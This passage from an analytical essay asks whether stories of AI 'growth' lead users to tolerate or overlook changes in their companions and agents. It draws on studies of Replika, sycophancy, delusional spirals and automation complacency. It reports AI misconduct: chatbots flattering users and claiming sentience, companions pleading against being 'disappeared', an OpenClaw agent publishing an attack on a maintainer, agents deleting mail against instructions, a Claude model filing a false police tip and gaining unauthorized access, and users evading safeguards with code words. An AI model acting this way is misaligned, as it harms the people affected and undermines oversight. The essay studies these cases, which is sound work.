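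In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described advances that continued after they had objected. In 85 reviews, some of which may be among the 177, users described safety measures that had failed, including downvotes, commands to stop and the setting that defines the companion as a friend or sibling. One reviewer had tried to teach the chatbot to stop, but said it kept trying to start a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote" (the researchers altered the wording slightly to protect privacy).

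Not all reviewers accepted the company's story. One complained that Replika "doesn't learn anything but your name". Another reasoned that if the chatbot did learn from conversations, people must have turned it into "a big pervert". That reviewer complained even while using learning to explain the fault, so a story about learning doesn't always keep users quiet.

The timing of the complaints suggests that the behavior came from the product. Complaints increased around September 2022, when Luka let the avatars send selfies. They peaked that December at just under 3% of the month's reviews, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after Luka restricted sexual features in 2023. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. The app changed in several ways over these years, so we can't identify a single cause from the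 timeline, but users' beliefs about growth probably don't explain the rise and fall.

The reviews tell us much less about tolerance, because everyone in the sample had complained. Namvarpour and colleagues cannot show how many other users received the same messages, attributed them to a learning phase and stayed silent. The negative-tone filter would have removed a cheerful review from a patient user who mentioned the advances. The length limit also removed the longest reviews, which had the most room to explain what a user had believed and for how long.

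### What chatbots say about themselves

Users see a company's text mainly when they install a product or look for help, but the model can repeat a story to them every day. Moore and colleagues analyzed 19 chat logs of delusional spirals. Claims to sentience made up about a fifth of the chatbots' messages and appeared in all but one of the logs. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. One chatbot told a story of self-discovery, writing, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

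The chatbot's claims of sentience often followed a cue from the user. It was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, and 2.3 times as likely after a user treated it as a person. In one log, the user cited articles and the views of acquaintances as evidence against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. This is the clearest sign in the logs of a model supplying both a story and a reason to ignore a warning about it.

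The counts are approximate. Moore and colleagues checked a sample by hand and rejected about a third of the labels their AI system had applied. Accuracy varied widely between categories.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same group of cases to test whether the chatbots were only echoing their users. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. The paper compared a statistical model in which each side influenced the other with one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The second model fit much worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom), so the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users went on to say. But the influence ran in both directions, which counts against the view that the user's belief is only a symptom.

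A vendor can change how readily its model goes along with a user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a troubled or conspiratorial user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 with the same 14 opening messages, through both the chat website and the interface for programmers. On the website, ChatGPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behavior as ChatGPT-5, including flattery, reinforcing delusions and raising the emotional stakes. Because the opening messages and the simulated user were the same, the difference most likely came from something OpenAI changed.

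This is better evidence than the chat logs of where such talk comes from, because the researchers chose which model each simulated user talked to. But Kirgis and colleagues did not measure growth stories separately, and a simulated user can't show what a person would have believed or overlooked. Both models are also now old.

### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

If products and models are to blame, even a sensible user should be at risk. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a mathematical model of a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but the model applies to any question with two possible answers. Suppose that Otto has in fact become careless, and that Marta is unsure whether it is careless or has matured. She discusses the matter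 with a chatbot, which could be Otto itself. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. Marta states one of the two views. The more she believes a view, the more likely she is to state it, and at the start she is undecided.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about Otto. Because Otto really is careless, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to carelessness and a 2/5 chance of pointing to maturity.
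3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her. It reports whatever would most increase her confidence in the view she has just stated, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Marta updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

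Each report multiplies the odds in favor of the view it supports by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. If Marta starts undecided, she will be 99% sure of the wrong view once she has received twelve more reports for it than for the right one, since 1.5¹² gives odds of about 130 to 1. Flattery makes such a surplus likely because support for a view makes her more inclined to state it again, which brings more support.

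Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but flattery in one reply out of ten was enough to make it significantly more common. When every reply was flattery, half of the users ended up sure of the wrong answer, because the outcome depended on which view they happened to state first. The paper cites an estimate that leading models in 2025 had a flattery rate between 50% and 70%.

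Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps but does not solve the problem, because it can still choose which true facts to tell. In the example, it holds at least one true fact in favor of Otto's maturity in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds, even though only 40% of all facts favor it. The chatbot could mention the errand that went well and leave out the email that Otto sent without asking.

Warning the user helps too. In another set of simulations, the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her and estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. The chatbot misled far fewer of these users, but still more than an impartial chatbot did when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery became so obvious that the user discounted it. A chatbot that flattered with only true statements misled these informed users more often than one that lied, probably because flattery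 is harder to detect when it consists of selected facts.

The simulations show that Marta would not have to be foolish to end up with a false belief about Otto. But the simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, whereas Marta could look at Otto's files or ask a friend. The simulated chatbot also strengthens whichever view the user states, rather than promoting a story of its own. The simulations therefore explain how a product can turn a passing thought into a conviction, but not how it introduces the thought.

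### Whether a supplied story does harm of its own

Even if a product gave Marta her belief, the belief could still affect what she does. Suppose she reads that odd messages are part of a learning phase, and so ignores one she would otherwise have reported. Since she ignored it because of what she believed, correcting that belief could help even if the vendor changed nothing else. She might also apply the belief to another agent whose maker never mentions growth.

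Owners sometimes supply the story themselves. P9, a participant interviewed by Feng and colleagues, already saw her agent as a partner when she created the file for its wishes. When people build their own companions, it is hard to separate the user's belief from the product's design because the same person is responsible for both.

Someone who blames the product can answer that these problems often arise even when users don't believe the AI is growing. Sentient's owner is told no growth story and still can't see why its replies have changed. A Replika user who never thought of the app as a pupil could find that the command to stop did nothing. Vice reported that most Replika users did not think their companion was sentient, even when it expressed what seemed like self-awareness. If such users also tolerate unwanted changes, the growth story can't be the main reason they do.

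An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give people the same kind of agent for several weeks and make the same change to every copy, such as having it stop asking before it sends emails. Half of the agents would talk about their own growth, and half would use plain language. Independently of this, the researchers would tell half of the owners that such agents mature with use, and the rest that software settings and stored notes can change how the agents behave. Later they would ask all the owners what had changed, whether it was a problem and what they had done about it.

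If the belief itself does harm, owners who had heard the maturation story should miss or excuse the change more often, even when their agents used plain language. If belief is only a symptom, the researchers' explanation should make little difference, while the agent's talk of growth should make people more tolerant whether or not they believe it. The researchers could then remove the talk of growth from the agents and introduce another change. Owners who still excused changes would be acting on a belief that had persisted after the talk that produced it stopped.

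Luka could run a smaller version with the buttons it already has. It could show the advice about levels 10 to 30 to a random half of new users and compare how often each half marked similar messages as offensive. A lower rate among those who saw the advice would mean it had reduced reports. Luka would still have to ask the users who didn't press the button whether they had noticed anything wrong.

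## The case that attached users notice changes first

The arguments so far imply that an attached user will overlook or excuse changes in her AI companion, but there are also good reasons to expect her to notice them first. Someone who sees her companion as a developing person follows it closely. She knows its jokes, what it tends to remember and how it says good night, much as a mother knows her child well enough to see an illness before a doctor could. A person who uses the same model only for cover letters has much less to compare against.

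*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of what makes up such knowledge. The theory is mainly about future household robots, but it draws on chatbot research. Over a long relationship, a user forms a picture of one particular agent from its appearance, voice, usual behavior and relationship to her. Some details matter more than others when she judges whether it is still the same agent. If Otto stopped using the nickname it had used for Marta since April, she would probably notice at once, but a new way of sorting her receipts might mean nothing to her. On this theory, a user who expects growth still has a baseline, because she updates her picture of the agent instead of discarding it.

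### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide. It did not alert users, according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Companions that used to return a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Users were reportedly unsure why this had happened or how long it would last. On March 24, Luka let anyone who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

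Users reacted almost immediately. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names and used software to classify the tone of each. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on every day but one for nearly a month. The study can't show how many hours users took to notice, because it counts from the date of the Italian order, and some of the first posts may have been about the order itself.

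Most of the sadness concerned the companions. In a random sample of 100 posts that the software had labeled sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether. The share of negative posts did not rise after Luka released another update, Ask Replika, in June 2023, so users were not simply hostile to updates. It also did not rise in the same weeks of 2022.

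Only subscribers had been able to use erotic roleplay, but people with free accounts said their companions' personalities had changed too. This is the episode's best sign of close attention, since these users had lost no obvious feature. But the forums were already full of complaints by then, which may have influenced what they noticed.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, to find out what makes a companion seem like a different one. Some users read that their companion had turned cold, while others read that it thought and acted as before. Those who imagined coldness rated their mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the company also offered a way back to the old version, mourning over the cold companion fell to 39. Among those told nothing had changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8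 to 16. The researchers suspect that the offer made these users wonder whether there was a hidden difference.

Another experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to an imagined improvement. People who imagined that their companion had become much better with language rated the feeling that it was no longer the same companion at 46, compared with 18 when nothing had changed. Their mourning was only slightly higher, at 21 compared with 14. Users can therefore see a welcome change as a change in who the companion is. But the researchers told every participant what the update had done, so the experiment cannot show whether users would have noticed the improvement on their own.

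### Changes that nobody announced

In 2024, users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, noticed a change the company had not announced. 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* quotes a user who dated it to about June 22. She had been able to choose among several distinct versions of Astarion, a character from the video game Baldur's Gate. Now they seemed interchangeable, remembered only the last message or two, and kept asking "can I ask you a question" without getting to the point. Another user ruled out her own messages as the cause, writing, "I haven't changed my input length/style/effort".

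The company told 404 Media that it had made no "major changes", but that it was always running tests and some users might have used a version that behaved differently. Nobody confirmed that this was the cause. If it was, users had detected an experiment just by talking to their characters, whereas Chauvin and colleagues needed hourly measurements of word probabilities to detect changes of this kind.

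These users were not all deeply attached, either. The woman who compared the Astarions used the app mostly to unwind and said the decline had not affected her much. She and others could also compare their characters with the originals outside the app. For example, a user whose Juri Han refuses to fight can tell that something is wrong because the character is a fighter in the game Street Fighter. Knowing a character well may help users notice changes more than believing that the character is someone.

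The protest was larger when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users had less to detect because OpenAI had advertised the new model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the published version of the study by De Freitas and colleagues, which covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums. Users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest, which found that people grieved for GPT-4o as they might for a dead friend.

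Users' comments after OpenAI restored GPT-4o are better evidence that they notice changes. Some complained that their companions were still different and that the model now refused erotic talk, according to Futurism's *404 Boyfriends*. The model had its old name again, so they must have been judging it by its behavior. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026 and said it had built the model's warmth into newer ones. In Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, four people with AI companions disagreed, saying the newer models did not communicate in the same way.

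### Who users blame

A user who notices a change still has to decide what caused it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people do this. They used a language model to find posts about losing or leaving a companion in five Reddit forums, then analyzed about 800 of them by hand. Users gave four kinds of explanation:

- The platform had interfered with the companion.
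- The companion itself had changed.
- The companion and the model were one thing, so a new model meant a new companion.
- The user had decided to end the relationship.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, referring to another companion app. A few disagreed. One reasoned that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were different neural networks, so companions on the new model would have the old memories without being "the same beings".

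A user who sees the companion as separate from the software can blame the platform for a strange or cold reply and go on believing that the companion's character hasn't changed. One user said that an upgrade to Claude had "possessed" her AI soulmate, who could no longer speak as herself. Others described companions "trapped behind the Safety Layer". Even a blog post critical of Luka, *replika your money or your wife* (2023), contrasted the company's filters with "the real output the AI model was trying to generate".

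Blaming the platform probably helps users notice further changes. They don't revise their idea of the companion after each disappointment, so they can still recognize replies that don't fit it. Some complained that the chatbot kept slipping out of character mid-conversation, as if the standard model had taken over. They responded by asking others for advice, attempting repairs and looking for ways around the restrictions.

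Users who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on what they had lost. They rarely discussed reversing the change, because they thought the companion had chosen it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues searched for exceptions and found few, although their summary of common patterns includes repeated attempts at repair even when users blamed the companion. It is also impossible to tell from the posts whether users' explanations caused their responses.

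Even if attached users notice changes first, they may not try to reverse them, which weakens the case for attached users. Suppose Marta notices that Otto has stopped asking before it sends her emails. If she blames an update, she may complain or try to restore the old behavior. If she thinks Otto has decided that it no longer needs to ask, she may respect the decision and leave the change in place. A growth story makes the second explanation more attractive.

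Blaming the platform can also lead users to oppose the wrong change. When a vendor adds a safeguard, a user who believes it hides her companion's real self may see the safeguard as a fault and getting around it as a rescue. One person interviewed by Lee and colleagues used "glow" as a code word for "love" because the usual word could trigger a restriction. Such a user would be quick to report a new limit but would have little reason to report a weakened one.

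### Pleas for survival

Lee and colleagues also found people who noticed odd behavior and took it as a sign of a self. Some companions asked their users to keep "memory documents" about the relationship, or wrote these themselves. Some said they were afraid of "disappearing". Users saw this as an instinct for self-preservation, and such moments often made them feel closer to the companion.

The pleas became more urgent when users considered moving their companions from ChatGPT to another service. Many users said their companion had encouraged the move. One companion expressed panic, and another asked its user for a voice call. Lee and colleagues think this apparent wish to survive probably motivated people to act, though they did not test whether users would have moved their companions anyway.

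A user who thought of the chatbot as software might have reported a program that pleaded to be copied elsewhere. These users could describe the behavior in detail, so they had noticed it, but they judged it differently and tried to save the companion. One participant who had learned more about the technology used that knowledge to excuse "a lot of glitches" in the companion "because he's a digital entity".

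A chatbot can also make its own replacement easier to accept by telling a story about growth. Sixth Tone quotes a woman who held a funeral for GPT-4o and had wanted to cancel her subscription once the model was gone. She said GPT-4o had asked her to "think of the new model as our child". She knew what was changing and when, and the story gave her a reason to keep subscribing.

### Changes that users might like

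The main objection to this case is that nearly all of the evidence concerns abrupt changes that users disliked. Users reported lost warmth, lost memory and new restrictions, whereas a loosened constraint might make an agent more pleasant to use. Replika's reviewers did report unwanted sexual advances, but these were unpleasant too.

The way researchers find their cases adds to the imbalance. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It includes only changes that completely cut off access to the companion or drew a documented negative reaction from users. The researchers analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after 19 of these changes. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose as soon as the changes began. This is strong evidence that sudden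 losses cause distress, but the study would not have included a slow change that users enjoyed.

Do and colleagues' 30 events include one flattering change. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. By the researchers' own rule, its inclusion means that some users objected, so people can evidently reject a chatbot for being too nice to them. However, this change came all at once, and it is unclear from the description whether anyone who complained had a companion.

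Two survey responses collected by Lee and colleagues come closer to showing what attached users think of flattery. One person welcomed GPT-5 because it was "not overblown", and another called a companion "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Both recognized the excessive flattery, but they said so after an update had reduced it. The responses don't show whether either person had objected while GPT-4o was still flattering them.

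None of these studies describes an attached user who caught a slow, flattering change while it was happening. This is only weak evidence that such users would miss one, because of how the researchers chose their cases. Ru's theory also leaves the question open. Its untested predictions include whether many small changes can add up to a break in identity. A user who keeps updating her picture of the agent could absorb each small change into it before comparing that change with the next. Experiments on gradual decline can test this better than forum posts can.

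It is also unclear whether attached users notice changes *first*. To test this, researchers would have to compare them with less attached users of the same product after the same change. The reaction was larger in the Replika forums than in the ChatGPT forums, but that isn't conclusive because the two updates were different. Attachment may only affect how strongly people respond to what they notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who treated their chatbot mainly as a tool also reported changes, with more annoyance than grief. One of them noticed a problem and checked whether others had it by asking the forum, "Is this just happening to me".

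## The case that ordinary inattention explains the misses

People stop checking things that usually work. A driver whose brakes have never failed doesn't test them before every trip. If Marta has stopped reading the emails that Otto sends in her name, she may have stopped for the same reason, and she would have missed the same changes even if she had thought of Otto as a mail program. On this view, the stories owners tell about growth have little to do with what they overlook.

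Psychologists use the term automation complacency for this lapse, in which people check an automated system less carefully because it has usually worked. They measured it decades before anyone had an AI companion, in people who had no reason to think the machine was growing up.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency harms performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

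For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the high and low shares every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a variable routine caught about four-fifths.

The participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. Marta's attention is also divided, because she has Otto write to the pharmacy so that she can do something else in the meantime.

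Some of the people with a constant routine had one that performed badly throughout, so good performance can't be the only reason people stopped looking. Steadiness seems to have mattered too. A routine that kept changing gave people regular reminders that it could fail. An agent that drifts slowly gives no such reminder, because it behaves much the same from one day to the next.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed. It found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. It also covered automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If trained professionals behave this way with machines they regard only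 as equipment, Marta's misses can be explained without her inexperience or her fondness for Otto.

Checking less is often sensible, too. Suppose Otto has written to the pharmacy 200 times without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1.5%, it would do this only about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Marta can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Reading every message to catch so few errors would waste her time. But the calculation assumes that Otto is still the system that wrote those 200 messages. If the vendor has since changed the model, or Otto's stored notes have changed how it treats requests, the old record may no longer apply, and Marta gets no new evidence of this because she has stopped reading the messages.

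The simulator differs importantly from Marta's situation because its malfunctions were definite events, and a participant who looked could tell that something was wrong. Marta could read an email from Otto carefully and still not realize that in April Otto would have asked her first.

### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, and Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that manual review "can become habitual".

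Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time and an automatic checker caught it 89% of the time. Some people who missed the command may have read it and been fooled by the disguise, so the test doesn't measure inattention alone. Anthropic was also arguing for the checker, which now handles most approvals on its consumer plans.

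The same users are much more critical when an agent shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans, according to the software vendor Hyrax. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. Marta, for example, might approve fifty of Otto's emails without reading them, then object at once if it proposed to take over all her correspondence. But if Otto's limit loosened one email at a time, she would never be shown the change as a plan.

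Anthropic has also studied how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that the default settings require approval for every action, so some users may simply be changing a setting they never liked.

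However, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If they had just grown complacent, they should interrupt less. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This can work well for a programmer, because broken code is usually easy to notice. It would not help Marta catch a weakened refusal, which gives no obvious sign that something is wrong. The study also provides little evidence about owners like her, because most of the use it covers is in software development.

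Sometimes there is too much to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes the company's study of its own staff. By August 2026, the agents employees started were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their week. One engineer compared the job to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about a juice box and a cut finger. With that much output, even wary people leave most of it unread.

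### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the change addressed a minor performance issue that the project had labeled as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the request because only human contributors could work on that issue. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published about him.

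The post was about 1,100 words long. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and discrimination and used personal information from the internet to argue that he was "better than this", as he recounts in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The code request, the attack and the apology all happened within 59 hours of continuous activity.

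The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh gives the fullest account of what the operator said in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. The agent's job was to find scientific software projects, fix bugs and answer comments, using reminders it scheduled for itself. It also kept a blog, so that the operator "could just read what it was doing".

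The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. After the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

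This is inattention on a large scale, but it may not be complacency. In the simulator, people checked less as they got used to a steady routine. The operator's account doesn't suggest that they once supervised the agent closely and then relaxed. They seem to have wanted an agent that could run without them, and they told it to stop asking.

The operator also published the agent's persona file. Where OpenClaw's default file has a line about becoming someone, this one had "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Another instruction, which began "Don't stand down," was for the agent to push back if it was right. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

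The operator could not reconstruct how the agent's character had come about. They did not know when "Don't stand down" or a line on championing free speech had entered the file or last changed. The agent could edit the file itself, and it may have picked up ideas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time early on. The published file still included an instruction to inform the user of any change. The agent may have ignored this instruction, or the operator may have missed the message or forgotten writing the lines.

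Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone's instruction or approval, citing the speed of the work, its factual errors, the writing style and the later apology. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, since the operator could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours and the only logs were of activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. He estimated a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent.

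Only part of that 75% involves drift. If the operator wrote the persona file more or less as published, they failed to foresee what it would lead to, but they did not miss a change. If the agent gradually rewrote the file, the operator missed the change that mattered most. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is a mix, in which the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some of the file, while other lines read like a model's work.

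The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and, in the statements Shambaugh quotes, did not describe the agent as growing up or finding itself. The case therefore supports the view that a person can overlook a great deal without a growth story. But thinking of the project as an experiment may have had a similar effect, because it gives a person a reason to let odd behavior continue and see what happens. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the result to switch the agent off.

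All of this comes from an anonymous person whom nobody has verified. As Shambaugh points out, the operator also had an incentive to play down their involvement. It is more comfortable to admit "I wasn't watching" than "I told it to", so the account is weakest as evidence that the operator wasn't paying attention, which is the claim that matters here.

### Professionals who missed things

People who work on AI safety can also trust an agent too much because it has worked well so far. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). On February 23, 2026, she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was much larger, and the instruction appears to have been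 lost when the program condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue later called this a "rookie mistake". The agent's record was genuine, but it came from a small inbox and was little evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. Her instruction was also only an advisory limit. The article cites an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test cases. Even so, Yue noticed the fault as soon as it had visible effects.

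It took Anthropic far longer to notice a false police tip. On July 18, 2026, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

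According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. The police had the tip in their records all along, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that it says had "minimal real-world impact".

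Anthropic took longer to notice another incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later had AI agents search for such cases, which led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed the set of transcripts that included this incident. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

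None of these reports suggests that anyone at Anthropic excused the behavior as growth. The company had logs, specialists and a strong interest in finding faults, and it still missed two serious ones for months. Marta could plausibly miss a change in Otto for equally ordinary reasons. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody was watching each of Anthropic's test runs, so there was no observer to become complacent, and the company had far more text to search than Marta does. The cases show that people can miss an agent's misconduct without a growth story, but not how much more likely Marta would be to miss it if she also believed one.

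### Seeing a change and leaving it alone

Inattention explains why someone doesn't look, but not why someone who has seen a change lets it stand. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun knew that something had gone wrong when the agent reported complaints about its post, but then let it run for days with little more than advice about professionalism. Lee and colleagues interviewed people who had listened closely to their AI companions' pleas for survival and took them as signs of a self, a judgment that more attention would not have changed.

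The inattention view predicts Yue's response. She had trusted the agent because it had worked, and when she saw it fail, she ran to stop it. When an owner sees a comparable failure and does nothing, something other than inattention must explain it. A growth story could be the cause, but the owner may also like the change or dread the effort of reversing it.

Users may also miss problems because they defer to the agent. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Experts are usually thought to make such decisions themselves. Because the choices were reasonable, the analysts were not necessarily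 letting a mistake through, but the trial shows how readily people accept an agent's preference without any story about its growth.

Someone who favors the inattention view can reply that attention comes in degrees. Marta may notice while cooking dinner that Otto no longer asks before sending emails, but never decide whether she minds. This is plausible, and it extends the explanation from noticing a change to judging it. It can't reasonably extend to P3, one of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed, because she gave the matter a good deal of thought, discussing her agent's instructions with it and then deleting much of them.

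The explanation also fits some uses of AI better than others. Otto sends emails in the background while Marta is busy, much as the automated routine ran while people tracked a target and managed fuel. A companion's user reads every message and is often doing nothing else, and people in the simulator who had only one task caught nearly everything. Inattention is therefore a good explanation for missing what is in unread emails and unopened memory files, but a poor one for missing a change in how a companion talks.

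Even when an owner leaves messages unread, an observer can find it hard to tell whether the reason is inattention or a growth story. P10, another of Feng's interviewees, wanted her agent to write to pen pals in private. A busy owner who trusted the agent might leave the same letters unread. With the letters and a free afternoon, the busy owner would probably read them, but P10 might choose not to.

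## Does calling a system a learner make people tolerate its errors?

An owner who notices a mistake still has to decide how much to rely on her agent. Suppose Marta's agent, Otto, gives the pharmacy the wrong date of birth and she catches it. If she thinks of Otto as finished software, she may stop letting it write to the pharmacy. If she thinks it is still learning, she may correct the date and change nothing else. She noticed the mistake in both cases, so inattention can't explain her choice.

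Psychologists have tested a similar question, mostly with programs that make forecasts. They measure reliance, or how much a person acts on a system's output. Their results are much more relevant to the maturation story than to the self-discovery story.

### Why people give up on algorithms

People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency and demonstrated it in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and estimated how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 estimates and saw the correct result after each. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would decide their bonus. People who had watched the model chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when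 they had seen it outperform them.

The same thing happened in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching a human forecaster, who made bigger mistakes, clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

One possible reason is that people expect a human to learn from a mistake and a program to repeat it. In four of the studies, participants compared the human and the model as forecasters on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated "learning from mistakes" between 3.67 and 3.91 and "getting better with practice" between 3.63 and 3.85, so they thought the human was better at both. These ratings were exploratory, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether the belief caused people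 to drop the model. But they suggested that people might use algorithms more if they were convinced that algorithms can learn.

### An advisor that gets better

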